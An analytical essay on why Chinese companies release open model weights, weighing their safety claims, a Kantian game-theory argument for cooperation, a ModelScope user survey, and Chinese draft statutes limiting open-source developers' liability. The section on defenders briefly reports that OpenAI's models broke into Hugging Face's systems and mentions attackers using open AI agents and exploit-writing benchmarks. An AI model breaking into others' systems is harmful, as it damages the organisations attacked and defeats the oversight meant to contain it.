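The claim about data is much easier to defend. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers keeps its patients' records in the building, as long as the software around the model does not connect to outside computers. Open weights are enough for this, because the hospital does not need the training data or training code. Andrew Stiefel of Endor Labs, a software security company, told Fortune (2025) that he saw little evidence that any data would reach the Chinese government if a company hosted DeepSeek's R1 itself.

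The hospital still needs machines to run the model. Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba published in August 2026, has 2.4 trillion weights, almost ninety times as many as the small Qwen3.8-27B. Webster estimates that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity. A hospital that can't afford this can rent the equipment, but then its records go to a cloud firm, though one the hospital has chosen.

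The companies' claim that openness makes models safer is true of data security. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both data security and safety from misuse and accidents, so a company can truthfully say that open weights improve *anquan* when it means only that a hospital can run the model on site and keep its records there. A criminal who runs the same model on their own computers gets the same privacy.

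### Whether it is safer for many to hold strong models

In August 2024, before DeepSeek became famous, Zhou defended open models by saying he did not want a few companies to control large models for profit (Sun, 2024). In March 2025 he added that countries short of money and expertise could use DeepSeek's models to build their own.

People who have a model's weights can use and adapt it, and no supplier can take that ability away, but the weights don't enable them to build the next model. Kotasthane and colleagues put the cost of training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 at around $200 million. Users who want to keep up therefore depend on a handful of firms continuing to release weights. Alibaba more or less admits this on its page, where it describes itself as absorbing a cost that small organisations cannot afford.

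This is a safety argument only if strong AI is also more dangerous in few hands than in many. Z.ai makes the most concrete case that it is. Attackers can already examine open-source software for weaknesses, and the people who maintain it often have small budgets and no access to the restricted American models. When it announced GLM-5.3, the company wrote that the world "must also have an open shield", according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over a thousand of them serious, in software that includes the Linux kernel. The figure may show that open models help defenders find flaws in other people's programs, but it is not evidence that openness helps anyone find the flaws in GLM.

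The best evidence that open models help defenders comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face wanted to use AI in its investigation, but the guardrails on American frontier models blocked its requests, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Andrew Ng, an American AI researcher, argues in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that a closed model caused the attack, other closed models failed to defend against it, and an open model succeeded. His point is a good one because an investigator has to handle the same hostile code as an attacker, so a filter can easily block the investigator by mistake.

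However, the case does not fully support Ng's conclusion. American companies could have solved the problem by approving genuine investigators quickly. GLM-5.2 was also some months behind the frontier, so its success is a reason to publish similar models but only a weak reason to publish the strongest ones. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* includes a reply from Papadatos, of the AI-risk group SaferAI, that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Axios reports that in August 2026 researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had also used open-source AI agents, in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, although "open-source" may refer to the software around the model and not its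 weights.

People discussing this argument often quote Zhou's March 2025 remark that "Not developing AI is the greatest insecurity." The remark is a reason to develop AI, which companies can also do while keeping their weights private.

### Alibaba's policy and its practice

The last part of Alibaba's page closely resembles the safety scientists' argument. Alibaba writes that it offers its most capable models only through its own tools and hosted service, to balance safety against the benefits of public access. It defends this by noting that developers who publish a model's weights lose controls such as monitoring and quick updates.

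The two halves of the page are consistent, because Alibaba could value outside inspection more than control for weak models but less for strong ones. That would be a sensible policy, and it would let outsiders study the smaller models for faults that the larger ones probably share. But the page gives no capability level at which control becomes more important, so nobody can check whether the company follows such a policy.

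Alibaba's conduct in 2026 is hard to explain by any such level. According to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, the company had kept its best models closed since late 2025. In the spring it published the weights of smaller Qwen 3.6 models but offered the strongest only as a service, and it also kept Qwen3.7-Max closed. On 19 July it announced that Qwen 3.8 would be open. Quartz reported the launch of Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August, describing it as the most capable Qwen so far and saying the weights would follow a week later. Alibaba released the weights that month, and the Qwen team wrote that it was bringing a Max-class model to open release "for the first time". On 3 September the policy page still stated that the company's most capable models were available only through its own service, although anyone could already download Qwen3.8-Max.

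If Alibaba kept Qwen 3.6 closed in the spring for safety, it should have kept a stronger model closed in August too, unless it had found better safeguards in between, and the page mentions none. Commercial motives explain the sequence more easily. OODA Loop's *Alibaba Unveils Third Closed-Source AI Model in Focus on Profit* describes the spring's closed releases as an attempt to earn money from flagship services, and Webster also thinks this is the most likely reason. Alibaba's huge cloud business gives it the machines to serve customers itself and other products to sell them. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* suggests a political reason for the July reversal, since President Xi had called for openness two days earlier. Nobody outside the company can be sure of either explanation.

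The licence for Qwen3.8-Max requires a firm that sells access to the model, or an AI assistant for office work built on it, to get a separate licence if its revenue passes $50 million in twelve months, according to eWeek. This condition depends on a user's revenue, not on what it does with the model. It will bring in money from large competitors, but a small criminal group could use the model without breaking it.

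Alibaba's description of managed access may still be accurate, since monitoring can catch an attacker even if the company set it up for profit. But the page is poor evidence that Alibaba decides which weights to publish based on safety.

### Companies that admit the risk

DeepSeek has made the clearest admission of risk. In its R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after the weights were released, the company accepts that sharing a model openly "introduces potential risks of misuse", as Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reports. In the same paper, Guo and colleagues rate the safety of R1 by itself as moderate, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, but as superior when R1 is used with DeepSeek's risk control system, a set of checks around the hosted model.

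People who download R1 get the weights without the hosted version's safety checks. By DeepSeek's own assessment, this makes the open version less safe than the hosted one even before anyone tampers with it. The company advises developers who build on open models to add comparable protection themselves. A hospital can do that, but the advice doesn't help against someone who downloaded the model to avoid such checks.

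Z.ai went further in August 2026 and held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks for security checks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 solved 54.4 per cent of a set of tasks that involve turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. The company also acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people modified or used them.

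Z.ai has less control over the model once it releases the weights. The company said that it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these precautions, only the effects of the training are included in the weights. Z.ai also reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but anyone who downloads the weights gets every skill in them. The restriction therefore seems to apply only to Z.ai's own service, unless the company published a weaker version.

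The GLM-5.3 licence also has a security clause. Firms with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a Z.ai security review before selling access to the model. Checking large cloud companies makes some sense, since they might serve millions of people, but smaller hosts and anyone who runs a private copy are exempt. According to noze, Z.ai alone decides what the review covers.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He is hardly neutral, since he was talking about a competitor's product weeks after his own company's models had broken into Hugging Face. Z.ai's admission deserves more weight because it goes against the company's interest.

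Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie had allowed for some secrecy even earlier. In May 2025, The Strategist reports, he wrote in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that China's AI industry should treat open and closed source as "two legs", which together would help the ecosystem to develop and protect national security. His support for both suggests he did not believe that openness always makes models safer.

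Zhou's warnings are harder to interpret because his company sells the kind of "security model" he recommends. According to CEOInterviews' *Zhou Hongyi on AI safety*, he told the Chinese broadcaster CGTN that DeepSeek's spread made AI security more urgent, and that he had suggested the country use such a model to prevent risks. He proposes using AI to supervise AI, and does not present the open release of weights as one of the risks.

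### The reasons that have nothing to do with safety

The founders mostly give reasons other than safety for publishing weights. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in 2024 that open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that contributing to it earned respect. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* explains that this respect helps him attract engineers who want to prove themselves. Liang also thought that secrecy gave a company only a temporary lead. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said that open models create demand for AI and therefore for computing, which Alibaba rents out.

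In March 2024, when Moonshot still kept its models closed, Yang said that anyone with a leading model would very likely be irrational to publish it, and that companies that were behind might do so to stir things up. By August 2025 he had published Kimi K2 and called the decision a mixture of conviction and strategy. As an example, he described a customer, a start-up that builds a legal assistant on K2. In May 2026, Moonshot technicians told The Strategist's writer that the research team favoured open source because of what it let them build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models.

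Webster adds two more reasons for releasing weights. One is investment, since DeepSeek showed start-ups how much attention an open release can bring. The other is the shortage of chips. A company with few chips struggles to serve customers while it trains its next model, but if it publishes the weights, other firms will serve the model instead. Kotasthane and colleagues reject the chip explanation. They point to spare capacity at Chinese cloud firms, and argue that if chips were the reason, the companies with the fewest would be the most open, whereas Alibaba has the most chips and has released the most models.

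That last argument depends on counting all models equally. From late 2025 until August 2026, Alibaba kept its strongest models closed, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which have far less computing power, published theirs. This is roughly what one would expect from the shortage. But it isn't conclusive, because a company with a large cloud business has good reason to keep its best model closed even if chips are plentiful.

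A commercial motive does not make a safety claim false. The hospital's records stay in the building regardless of what Alibaba hopes to earn. But motives help predict what companies will do next. If Yang was right in 2024, a Chinese company will publish its best weights while it is behind and stop once it leads. The safety scientists would want it to be most careful at that point, and they might get that caution for commercial reasons that have little to do with their arguments.

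## The policy scholars' argument from cooperation, and a survey of practitioners

Some Chinese policy scholars hope that companies will find a more durable reason to share weights than commercial advantage. In *Open-Source AI*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that the main value of open AI is cooperation, and that its risks should be addressed by reforming governance. They do not propose withholding any models.

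Three of the report's eight writers work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two at Tsinghua, one at Beihang University in Beijing, and two at AliResearch, Alibaba's research institute. Xue Lan is named as one of four advisers, but he may not agree with every sentence. The report lists two Shanghai government bodies, one of them the city's internet regulator, as "guiding institutions", so it is closer to official thinking than an ordinary journal article, though it is not policy.

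### Why the scholars prefer cooperation to competition

Jia and colleagues begin with the "scaling law", the observation that models improve fairly predictably as developers add data and computing power. A company guided only by this law will gather as much of both as it can and keep its methods secret, and costs will rise until only a few rivals are left. The scholars do not deny that competition is useful, but they think DeepSeek's V3 and R1 showed its limits, for three reasons. First, a company with modest resources can build a strong model, so spending the most does not guarantee a lead. Second, progress also depends on many things besides spending, such as model design and libraries of formal mathematical rules, so there is no single thing to compete for. Third, AI benefits society only when people in ordinary industries fit it to their work, and laboratories cannot do this for them.

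The first reason is weaker than the scholars need it to be, because DeepSeek built R1 in competition with richer companies. The last reason is better, because a laboratory cannot know what every hospital and factory wants from a model, and open weights let those users find out for themselves.

According to Jia and colleagues, cooperation plays a different role in open-source AI than in open-source software. The software movement aimed to secure four freedoms, to use, study, change and redistribute a program, and cooperation was a by-product. Few people have the equipment and skill to exercise those freedoms alone with a large AI model, so the scholars make cooperation the aim.

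They also admit that people cannot write a model together the way they write code, because models are too complex and too hard to interpret. The same difficulty weakens the companies' argument that openness makes models safer. *Some thoughts on artificial intelligence models and open source*, an article in a Chinese computing journal, makes the more ambitious proposal that language models become infrastructure that the whole world maintains. Shared maintenance could work for the tools, tests and data around a model, but it is hard to see how it would work for the weights.

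Jia and colleagues write that openness should be valued but not left to develop in disorder. They want developers and users to make safety part of the open-source spirit, and to close the gap between those who can manage AI risks and those who cannot. They praise Chinese model-sharing communities for their codes of conduct, reviews of model content and use of independent safety tests. They mention that releasing frontier models will change the conditions for safety governance, but they don't describe what a developer should do if a model does poorly on a safety test.

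Xu and Wang (2025), a physicist and a humanities scholar at Southeast University in Nanjing, take a similar approach in *The Evolution of Governance Paradigms in Open-Source AI*. They call open-source AI an irreversible global trend and expect its governance to move from control by one authority towards collaboration among many parties. If they are right about the trend, one company achieves little by withholding a model. However, the trend is not irreversible in the safety scientists' sense, which applies only to the release of a particular set of weights. Companies decide separately whether to release models and can change their decisions, as Alibaba did in 2026.

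State-run China Daily's *AI development should be innovative, inclusive and cooperative, not zero-sum* (2026) later drew the contrast more sharply, presenting closed and open-weight models as "two opposing paradigms", the first locking up the gains from AI and the second sharing them.

### From a Nash to a "Kantian" equilibrium

Jia and colleagues divide cooperation into three parts: the parties recognise that they depend on one another, look for common interests, and change how they decide. They describe the last part, which is the most unusual, as a move from a Nash equilibrium to a "Kantian equilibrium", but give no worked example. A game with invented numbers can illustrate this move.

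Two companies have each finished a model and must choose whether to share its weights. If both share, each can build on the other's work and gains 3. If both withhold, each gains 1. If only one shares, it gains 0, and its rival gains 4 by using the shared work while keeping its own secret.

| | The other company shares | The other company withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Your company shares | You gain 3 | You gain 0 |
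| Your company withholds | You gain 4 | You gain 1 |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither company can do better by changing only its own choice. If a company expects the other to share, it gains 4 by withholding and 3 by sharing, so it withholds. If it expects the other to withhold, it gains 1 by withholding and 0 by sharing, so it still withholds. The other company reasons the same way, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by both sharing. Economists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma.

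The Yale economist John Roemer developed the Kantian alternative. Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, has each player ask a different question: which action would I most like all of us to take? An action s\* is a "simple Kantian equilibrium" if, for every player i and every available action s,

V_i(s\*, …, s\*) ≥ V_i(s, …, s),

where V_i is what player i gains. The player compares only the outcomes in which everybody does the same thing. In the table those are 3 and 1, so both companies share.

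Roemer insists that cooperation differs from altruism, and that a person can choose this way purely out of self-interest because everyone's cooperation makes that person better off. Jia and colleagues instead explain the idea through empathy, and quote the Confucian rule against doing to others what you would not want done to you. Roemer's version is easier to believe of a company, but it still requires the company to ignore the 4 it could gain by withholding while its rival shares.

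The size of that temptation also matters. Suppose the only player to withhold gained 8 rather than 4. If players can leave their choices to chance, each would now prefer that both share with a probability of three in four, which gives an average gain of 3.25, slightly more than the 3 from always sharing. Roemer finds more generally that his equilibrium involves less than full cooperation when the gain from defecting against a cooperative partner is very large. So if being the only company with a secret is valuable enough, even Kantian reasoning does not imply that everyone should share everything.

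### What the companies would have to be like

Roemer does not expect strangers to reason this way. *Experiment-inspired comments on John Roemer's theory of cooperation* (Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre, 2017) quotes him as saying that trust must come from past experience, and that Nash equilibrium is the rational solution of a game that people truly play only once.

The two economists had run such a game for money. Each participant earned €10 if both cooperated and €6 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned €1 and the other earned €15. Although each pair played only once, 13 of the 46 participants, or 28 per cent, cooperated. In another version, they assured participants that the other player was cooperating, and the share rose to 49 per cent. When they replaced the other player with the temperature in Istanbul and kept the payments the same, none of 20 participants chose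 the "cooperative" option.

These results partly support the scholars, since some people do treat a partner differently from an impersonal event like the weather. But about half of the participants took the larger payment even when they knew the other player was cooperating. A company that sees its rival's weights online is in much the same position. It releases models repeatedly, which gives it a chance to build trust, but unlike the participants, it has to answer to investors.

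Roemer also notes that his equilibrium typically does not exist in games where the players' situations differ. If one company is so far ahead that it gains 5 when both withhold, and the rest of the table stays the same, it would prefer that both withhold, because 5 is more than the 3 it gets when both share. The follower would still prefer that both share, so the Kantian question cannot settle what they should do. The leader's preference matches Yang Zhilin's 2024 view of companies that are ahead. The cooperation argument is therefore least reliable for the most capable models, the ones that worry the safety scientists.

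Companies may also share without any Kantian reasoning. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face to estimate why developers open their models. They found that the short-term benefits covered less than half of the costs at the time, and that longer-term considerations played a central role. Openness at a short-term loss can therefore be an investment. Suppose that each company in the game gains an extra 2 in the long run from sharing, because more people use its models. If the other company shares, sharing then brings 5 and not sharing brings 4. If the other company doesn't share, sharing brings 2 and not sharing brings 1. Each company therefore shares out of self-interest, and the Nash equilibrium is the cooperative one.

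Other accounts of Chinese open weights fit this version of the game better than the original. *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights*, a Chinese article on regulating open weights, explains their release as a strategy to spread a technical ecosystem, offset foreign limits on computing power and speed up the adaptation of Chinese chips. Caixin Global's *The Real Flaw in China's AI Strategy* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as part of an aggressive effort to win developers and business users worldwide. Companies with these motives can still produce something everybody uses, which Jia and colleagues could count as cooperation, but it would probably last only as long as sharing benefited the companies.

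### The downloader who gives nothing back

The game has only two players, and both have a model to share. A criminal who downloads the weights to attack a hospital has no model to offer in return and isn't looking for a rule that everyone could follow. Roemer's simple equilibrium requires all players to have the same actions available, so it cannot describe the criminal's choice. The scholars' appeal to empathy doesn't help either, because the criminal can take what the two companies share however well they cooperate.

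The table also omits the hospital. Together, the companies gain 6 if both share and 2 if both withhold. If the two releases do more than 4 units of harm to everyone else, net of what they gain from using the models, society would be better off if both companies withheld, but the Kantian equilibrium between them would still be to share. Roemer shows that his equilibrium is efficient in many games, but only in the sense that no player could gain without another player losing, which leaves out the effects on people outside the game.

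The companies' payoffs could also include the harm from releases. Suppose each release reduces both companies' payoffs by 1.5, perhaps because attackers turn the models against them. If both share, each now gets 0, and if both withhold, each gets 1, so a Kantian company prefers that everyone withhold. Roemer's question can therefore support joint restraint as well as openness. It could even support the safety scientists' proposal to delay a release, which achieves little if a rival publishes an equal model. A company that asked what it wanted all developers to do might agree to a delay that it would never choose alone. Whether the reasoning favors openness or restraint depends on how much harm a release does, which Jia and colleagues do not estimate.

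The scholars could reply that they want cooperation among people who defend against misuse, and that an attacker need not take part. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China to open vs. closed* (2026) includes a version of this reply. It argues that China and the United States have all the more reason to embrace open source and work together on safety guidelines and evaluation because bad actors may misuse open models. Working together on safety is sensible, because both governments would suffer from such attacks and could share warnings or agree on tests. But they could do this whether or not their companies published weights, and they might well agree that nobody should release some models.

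### What ModelScope's users answered

Jia and colleagues also surveyed people who use open models. They ran the survey from 14 to 19 July 2025 with ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing website, which resembles Hugging Face. They advertised it on the site's home page and in its developer groups, and received 1,136 valid responses. They believe it was the first survey of the views of people who take part in Chinese open-source AI.

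Seventy per cent of respondents said they had joined an open-source AI community because they believed AI should be open, and 43 per cent because the community's computing power and tools made models easier to use. Only 12 to 21 per cent chose each of the other reasons, which were the models' performance, their variety and useful feedback from other members. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer.

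The survey then listed six possible benefits of openness: improved safety, faster innovation, lower costs, meeting varied needs, a shorter time to market and wider use. Jia and colleagues count respondents as supporting a benefit if they said it occurred "sometimes" or was "large". By that measure, improved safety had the least support, at 61 per cent, and each of the others had more than 70 per cent. Only 28 per cent thought the safety benefit large, compared with 42 per cent for innovation. The 61 per cent figure probably overstates agreement with the companies, because it includes people who think openness improves safety only sometimes.

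Respondents also gave their reasons for choosing open or closed models. The percentages below come from the survey's chart.

| Reason | For choosing open models | For choosing closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | 56% | 29% |
| Easier to deploy | 48% | 27% |
| Better control of the system's safety or security risks | 32% | 43% |
| More support and resources | 26% | 25% |
| Better fit to the user's needs | 24% | 24% |
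| Faster route to market | 21% | 22% |
| More technical flexibility | 18% | 8% |
| Better performance | 12% | 27% |
| More users | 8% | 8% |
| Greater public trust | 8% | 12% |

Better risk control was the most common reason for choosing closed models, well ahead of lower cost. But it was also the third most common reason for choosing open ones.

The most cited obstacle to using open-source AI was unknown safety risks, at 37 per cent, followed by insufficient openness at 36, uncertain long-term support at 26 and problems of legal compliance at 23. Shortages of skilled people, weaker performance than closed models and a lack of suitable computing power each drew between 16 and 18 per cent. Only 1 per cent saw no obvious obstacle. Jia and colleagues infer that people worry more about uncertain dangers than about breaking clear rules. That is reasonable, but the first two obstacles are effectively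 level, since even in a random sample of this size, chance alone could move either figure by almost three points.

Nearly half of the respondents said openness had already brought them gains (15 per cent large, 34 per cent small). Another 31 per cent expected gains soon, and 20 per cent expected none for a long time. About 61 per cent agreed that open AI would become safer, while 30 per cent were neutral. Roughly 65 per cent expected regulatory pressure to grow.

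### How much the answers are worth

ModelScope claimed more than 16 million developers at the time, so roughly one in 14,000 answered. A sample that small can be reliable if it is random, but these respondents volunteered on a website devoted to open models, so it is unsurprising that 70 per cent of them believed in openness. Developers who use only closed services would probably have answered differently, as would hospital staff who must work with whatever model their hospital buys. The report does not break the answers down by occupation or employer.

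The doubts about safety are more informative, because this group had less reason than most to express them. Alibaba's involvement also makes them more informative. It ran the website, employed two of the report's writers, and benefits when people trust open models, yet the report included results that do not encourage that trust. The results also appeared under the guidance of Shanghai's internet regulator only six months after R1, which may have affected how freely people could voice doubts. Still, 37 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the share of Chinese developers who worry about open models, since a different group of volunteers might have produced a quite different figure.

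It is also unclear what respondents were worried about, because the Chinese questions use the broad word *anquan*. A small firm might choose a closed model for better *anquan* because the supplier repairs faults and filters out forbidden text, while a bank might choose an open one to keep its data at home. This may explain why so many respondents gave *anquan* as a reason for choosing each kind of model. Neither example has much to do with someone using the weights to attack others. The question concerned the risks of a system that the respondent might use, and no question covered whether a developer should withhold a dangerous model. The survey therefore offers little support for the safety scientists' position, even where it casts doubt on the companies' claim.

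The text and charts differ slightly. The text gives 61 per cent for improved safety, but the chart shows 34 per cent for "sometimes" and 29 for "large", which makes 63. Rounding could explain a total of 62, but not 61. The text also gives 47 per cent for easier deployment as a reason for choosing open models, while the chart shows 48, and it mentions nine reasons while the chart lists ten. These look like slips made in haste, since the survey closed on 19 July and the results were published the same month. None of them changes the order of the answers, and even at 63 per cent, safety is seven points behind the next benefit, lower cost.

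## Why legal scholars want to limit the liability of open-source developers

The policy scholars want companies to share their models but do not settle who should be liable when a shared model harms someone. Two groups of Chinese legal scholars have each proposed an answer in a complete draft statute. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences leads the group behind the Model AI Law, which has had three versions since 2023. Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law leads the group behind the Scholars' Draft of March 2024. Both groups would reduce the liability of developers who give their models away, though the later versions of the Model AI Law would require a good deal from these developers in return, while the Scholars' Draft would require almost nothing.

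A developer that releases a model could face a lawsuit from an injured person, a fine from a regulator, or a requirement to get a permit before release. A legal provision that removes one of these burdens may leave the others in place.

### The Model AI Law, 2023 to 2025

The first version, from August 2023, offers open-source developers no relief. Its English translation, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), mentions them only in Article 16, under which the state encourages universities and companies to build open-source platforms and communities. They have the same duties as everyone else, because anyone who offers AI services to the public counts as a provider, whether or not they charge. Under Article 66, a developer that causes damage by neglecting its duties must pay compensation unless it can prove that it was not at fault. Fines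 go up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for refusing to correct a violation, and in serious cases to 50 million yuan or 4 per cent of the previous year's revenue. The AI authority would also draw up a "negative list" of products that nobody may develop or offer without a permit.

A developer that had published a model's weights could not have carried out some of these duties, because it would no longer have controlled the model. Article 43 requires the maker of a foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which others build) to stop serving anyone who seriously breaks the law. Article 34 requires developers to suspend or take down a product while a known problem remains unsolved. The drafters presumably did not mean to discourage open release, given Article 16, but a cautious company lawyer could well have advised against it.

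The second version corrected this in April 2024. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) presented the added detail on open source as one of its main features. The new Article 71 has two rules:

1. People who supply "certain code modules" needed for AI development, free and as open source, bear no legal liability if they clearly disclose what the modules do and what risks they carry.
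2. People who supply AI itself, free and as open source, may have their liability reduced or waived. They must show that they run a compliance system that meets national standards and that they have taken matching safety measures.

"Legal liability" could include fines as well as compensation. In the University of Cologne's *Q&A with the creators of China's expert draft AI law*, the drafters explain the first rule in terms of damages. They also describe Article 75, under which any developer with an effective compliance system, open or closed, can avoid a fine or get a lighter one. The extra benefit for open-source developers is therefore mostly protection in lawsuits. Neither rule mentions permits, so a free model on the negative list would apparently still need one.

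A third version followed in June 2025. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, finds that its open-source provisions differ from the second version's only in numbering, with both rules now in Article 83. However, the drafters added a definition of open-source AI as a system released to the public under an open-source licence, with core elements such as the weights in accessible form. Training data need only accompany it "appropriately", depending on the technology. Chinese companies already release models in much this way. The definition also suggests that model weights count as AI under the second rule rather than as a code module under the first. If so, a risk notice alone would not be enough to protect a laboratory that publishes a model.

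The definition also requires the system to be open enough for people to run it locally and modify it freely. That freedom lets downloaders remove safeguards, but a developer who prevented modification could hardly qualify for relief from liability.

Article 21, the other large addition, allows developers of open-source foundation models to train them on lawfully obtained works without permission or payment, unless the copyright holder has explicitly refused. For a company that trains on billions of pages, this exemption could easily be worth more than the relief from lawsuits over harm. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) had reported a similar proposal in April of that year. The drafters also kept the second version's incentives, including tax breaks and encouragement for public bodies to buy open-source products that meet national standards.

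### The Scholars' Draft

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the liability of open-source developers in two articles. Under Article 90, a firm that builds on a foundation model is liable for harm caused by its own unlawful product. The foundation model's provider becomes jointly liable if it knew or should have known about the illegal activity and did nothing, which means the injured person can collect the whole sum from either of them. The article's final sentence exempts open-source models.

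This exemption is surprisingly wide. It applies even when a provider knows what a customer is doing, and the provider does not have to give a risk notice, have a compliance system or offer the model for free to qualify.

Article 95 is wider still, because it exempts "free and open-source AI" from the law altogether. Under the law, the developer of a free open model would therefore have no duty to assess its risks before release or to report a serious incident, and could not be fined. The rules for "critical AI" would not apply either. They cover foundation models above a certain size and scale of use, and require registration, a yearly risk assessment and an emergency plan. Even Article 77, which requires developers of very general AI to align it with human values and test it regularly, would not apply to a free open model.

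The two articles overlap, because if the law does not cover any free open-source AI, only open models that are not free need the exemption in Article 90. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max might be one, since large firms that sell access to it need a separate licence. It is hard to be sure because the draft does not define "free" or "open-source".

Members of both groups explained their thinking in a May 2024 symposium in the journal *人工智能法* ("Artificial Intelligence Law"; Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Zhang Linghan wrote that whoever builds on a foundation model should bear the liability, while the foundation model's provider should have a suitable duty of care. She may have meant only closed models, because her group's draft imposes no such duty on providers of free open models.

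| Provision | Who benefits | What it lifts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI Law, 2023 | No one | Nothing | None |
| Model AI Law, 2024 and 2025, first rule | Suppliers of code modules | All legal liability | Free, open source, functions and risks disclosed |
| Model AI Law, 2024 and 2025, second rule | Suppliers of AI | Some or all legal liability | Free, open source, compliance system, safety measures |
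| Scholars' Draft, Article 90 | Providers of open-source foundation models | Joint liability for what others do with the model | Open source |
| Scholars' Draft, Article 95 | Providers of free open-source AI | Every duty and penalty in the law | Free, open source |

Developers outside the scope of this law could still be liable under others. Article 95 also excludes people who use AI for private and family matters, and Han Xuzhi of East China University of Political Science and Law, another of the drafters, notes that the Civil Code governs them instead. The Civil Code presumably governs open-source developers too, so they could still face an ordinary negligence claim.

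### The reasons for relief

The main reason, which Han gives in the symposium, is that suppliers of open models cannot in practice control how others use the models, so duties that depend on such control make little sense. He adds that the open-source ecosystem is an important part of the AI industry, and that extra duties for suppliers of free models would certainly damage it.

Han is right that developers have little control over a model after they release it. The safety scientists conclude from this that developers should be more careful before release, while Han concludes that the law should require less of them. His conclusion holds for harm that arises from later use and that nobody could have prevented earlier, but not for harm that the developer could have prevented before release.

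Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, points out that an AI product may pass through many firms before it reaches a user. She worries that an unbalanced division of responsibility among them will discourage innovators and investors. She objects that lawmakers tend to hold the service provider liable, although it has little control over the technology. Among other remedies, she suggests exempting open-source models. But exempting the original developer would shift more of the liability to the service provider, which would worsen the problem she describes. A small firm that builds on an open model also knows less about its hidden faults than the laboratory that trained it.

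The condition that the model be free implies a third reason. A laboratory that gives away its weights collects no payment for them, so it seems unfair to hold it liable like a seller. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, objects that this idea revives the old legal immunity of charities, which he calls discredited. Ordinary tort law (the law of compensation for harm) does not excuse people for injuring others just because they were being generous. Choi is not writing about China, but his objection fits the large Chinese companies even better than charities, because their generosity is partly commercial. Alibaba, for example, rents out the computers on which people run its free models. A hobbyist who publishes a small model has a much better claim to sympathy, but both drafts treat hobbyists and large companies alike.

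The drafters also fear that lawsuits would stop releases. Millions of people may download a model, so a university laboratory that earns nothing from it could face claims far larger than it could pay. This fear is plausible, but Han and Cheng do not name any release that it prevented. Chinese companies kept releasing models without such liability relief in force, though the first large court award against a developer might make them reconsider.

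These arguments rest on a judgement about China's position in AI. Zhang Linghan calls China a "leading pursuer" that has to give its companies room for mistakes. She quotes the saying that not developing is the greatest insecurity, citing a *People's Daily* report from June 2023 on a meeting between Premier Li Qiang and German business leaders. Zhou Hongyi's similar remark in March 2025 therefore repeated an official phrase that was nearly two years old.

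### Who pays for a loss of one million yuan

Suppose a laboratory releases a model's weights for free, with a notice that the model sometimes misreads tables of figures. A firm trains the model further on accounting records and sells it as a bookkeeping service. The service misreads an invoice, and a customer pays out one million yuan it cannot recover. Suppose also that if there were no special rule for open source, a court would hold the firm responsible for 700,000 yuan because it never checked the payments, and the laboratory for 300,000 because it missed a fault it should have found.

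| Rules | What the laboratory owes |
|---|---|
| Model AI Law, 2023 | 300,000 yuan, unless it proves that it was not at fault |
| Model AI Law, 2024 and 2025, with only a risk notice | 300,000 yuan |
| Model AI Law, 2024 and 2025, with a proper compliance system | Anything from nothing to 300,000 yuan |
| Scholars' Draft | Nothing under the draft itself, though other laws might apply |

The third result is vague because liability "may" be reduced or waived, and the article does not say by how much. A laboratory that spends heavily on compliance could not be sure how much this would reduce its liability, if at all.

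Under the Scholars' Draft, the firm must pay compensation if it failed in its duties, for example by skipping the risk assessment that Article 42 requires before it offers the service. If the service counts as critical AI, the firm has to prove that it was not at fault. But if an ordinary service harms a customer even though the firm met all its legal duties, the customer cannot claim compensation under Article 85 and would have to rely on its contract or on product liability law.

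Relieving the laboratory of liability also means that someone else must bear 300,000 yuan of the loss. The customer could argue that Article 90 makes the firm that built on the model liable for the full million. The firm would answer that it should not have to pay for the laboratory's mistake. The Model AI Law's articles on open source do not resolve this either. If the firm goes bankrupt, the customer bears the loss however this is resolved, so whether the laboratory is exempt matters a great deal.

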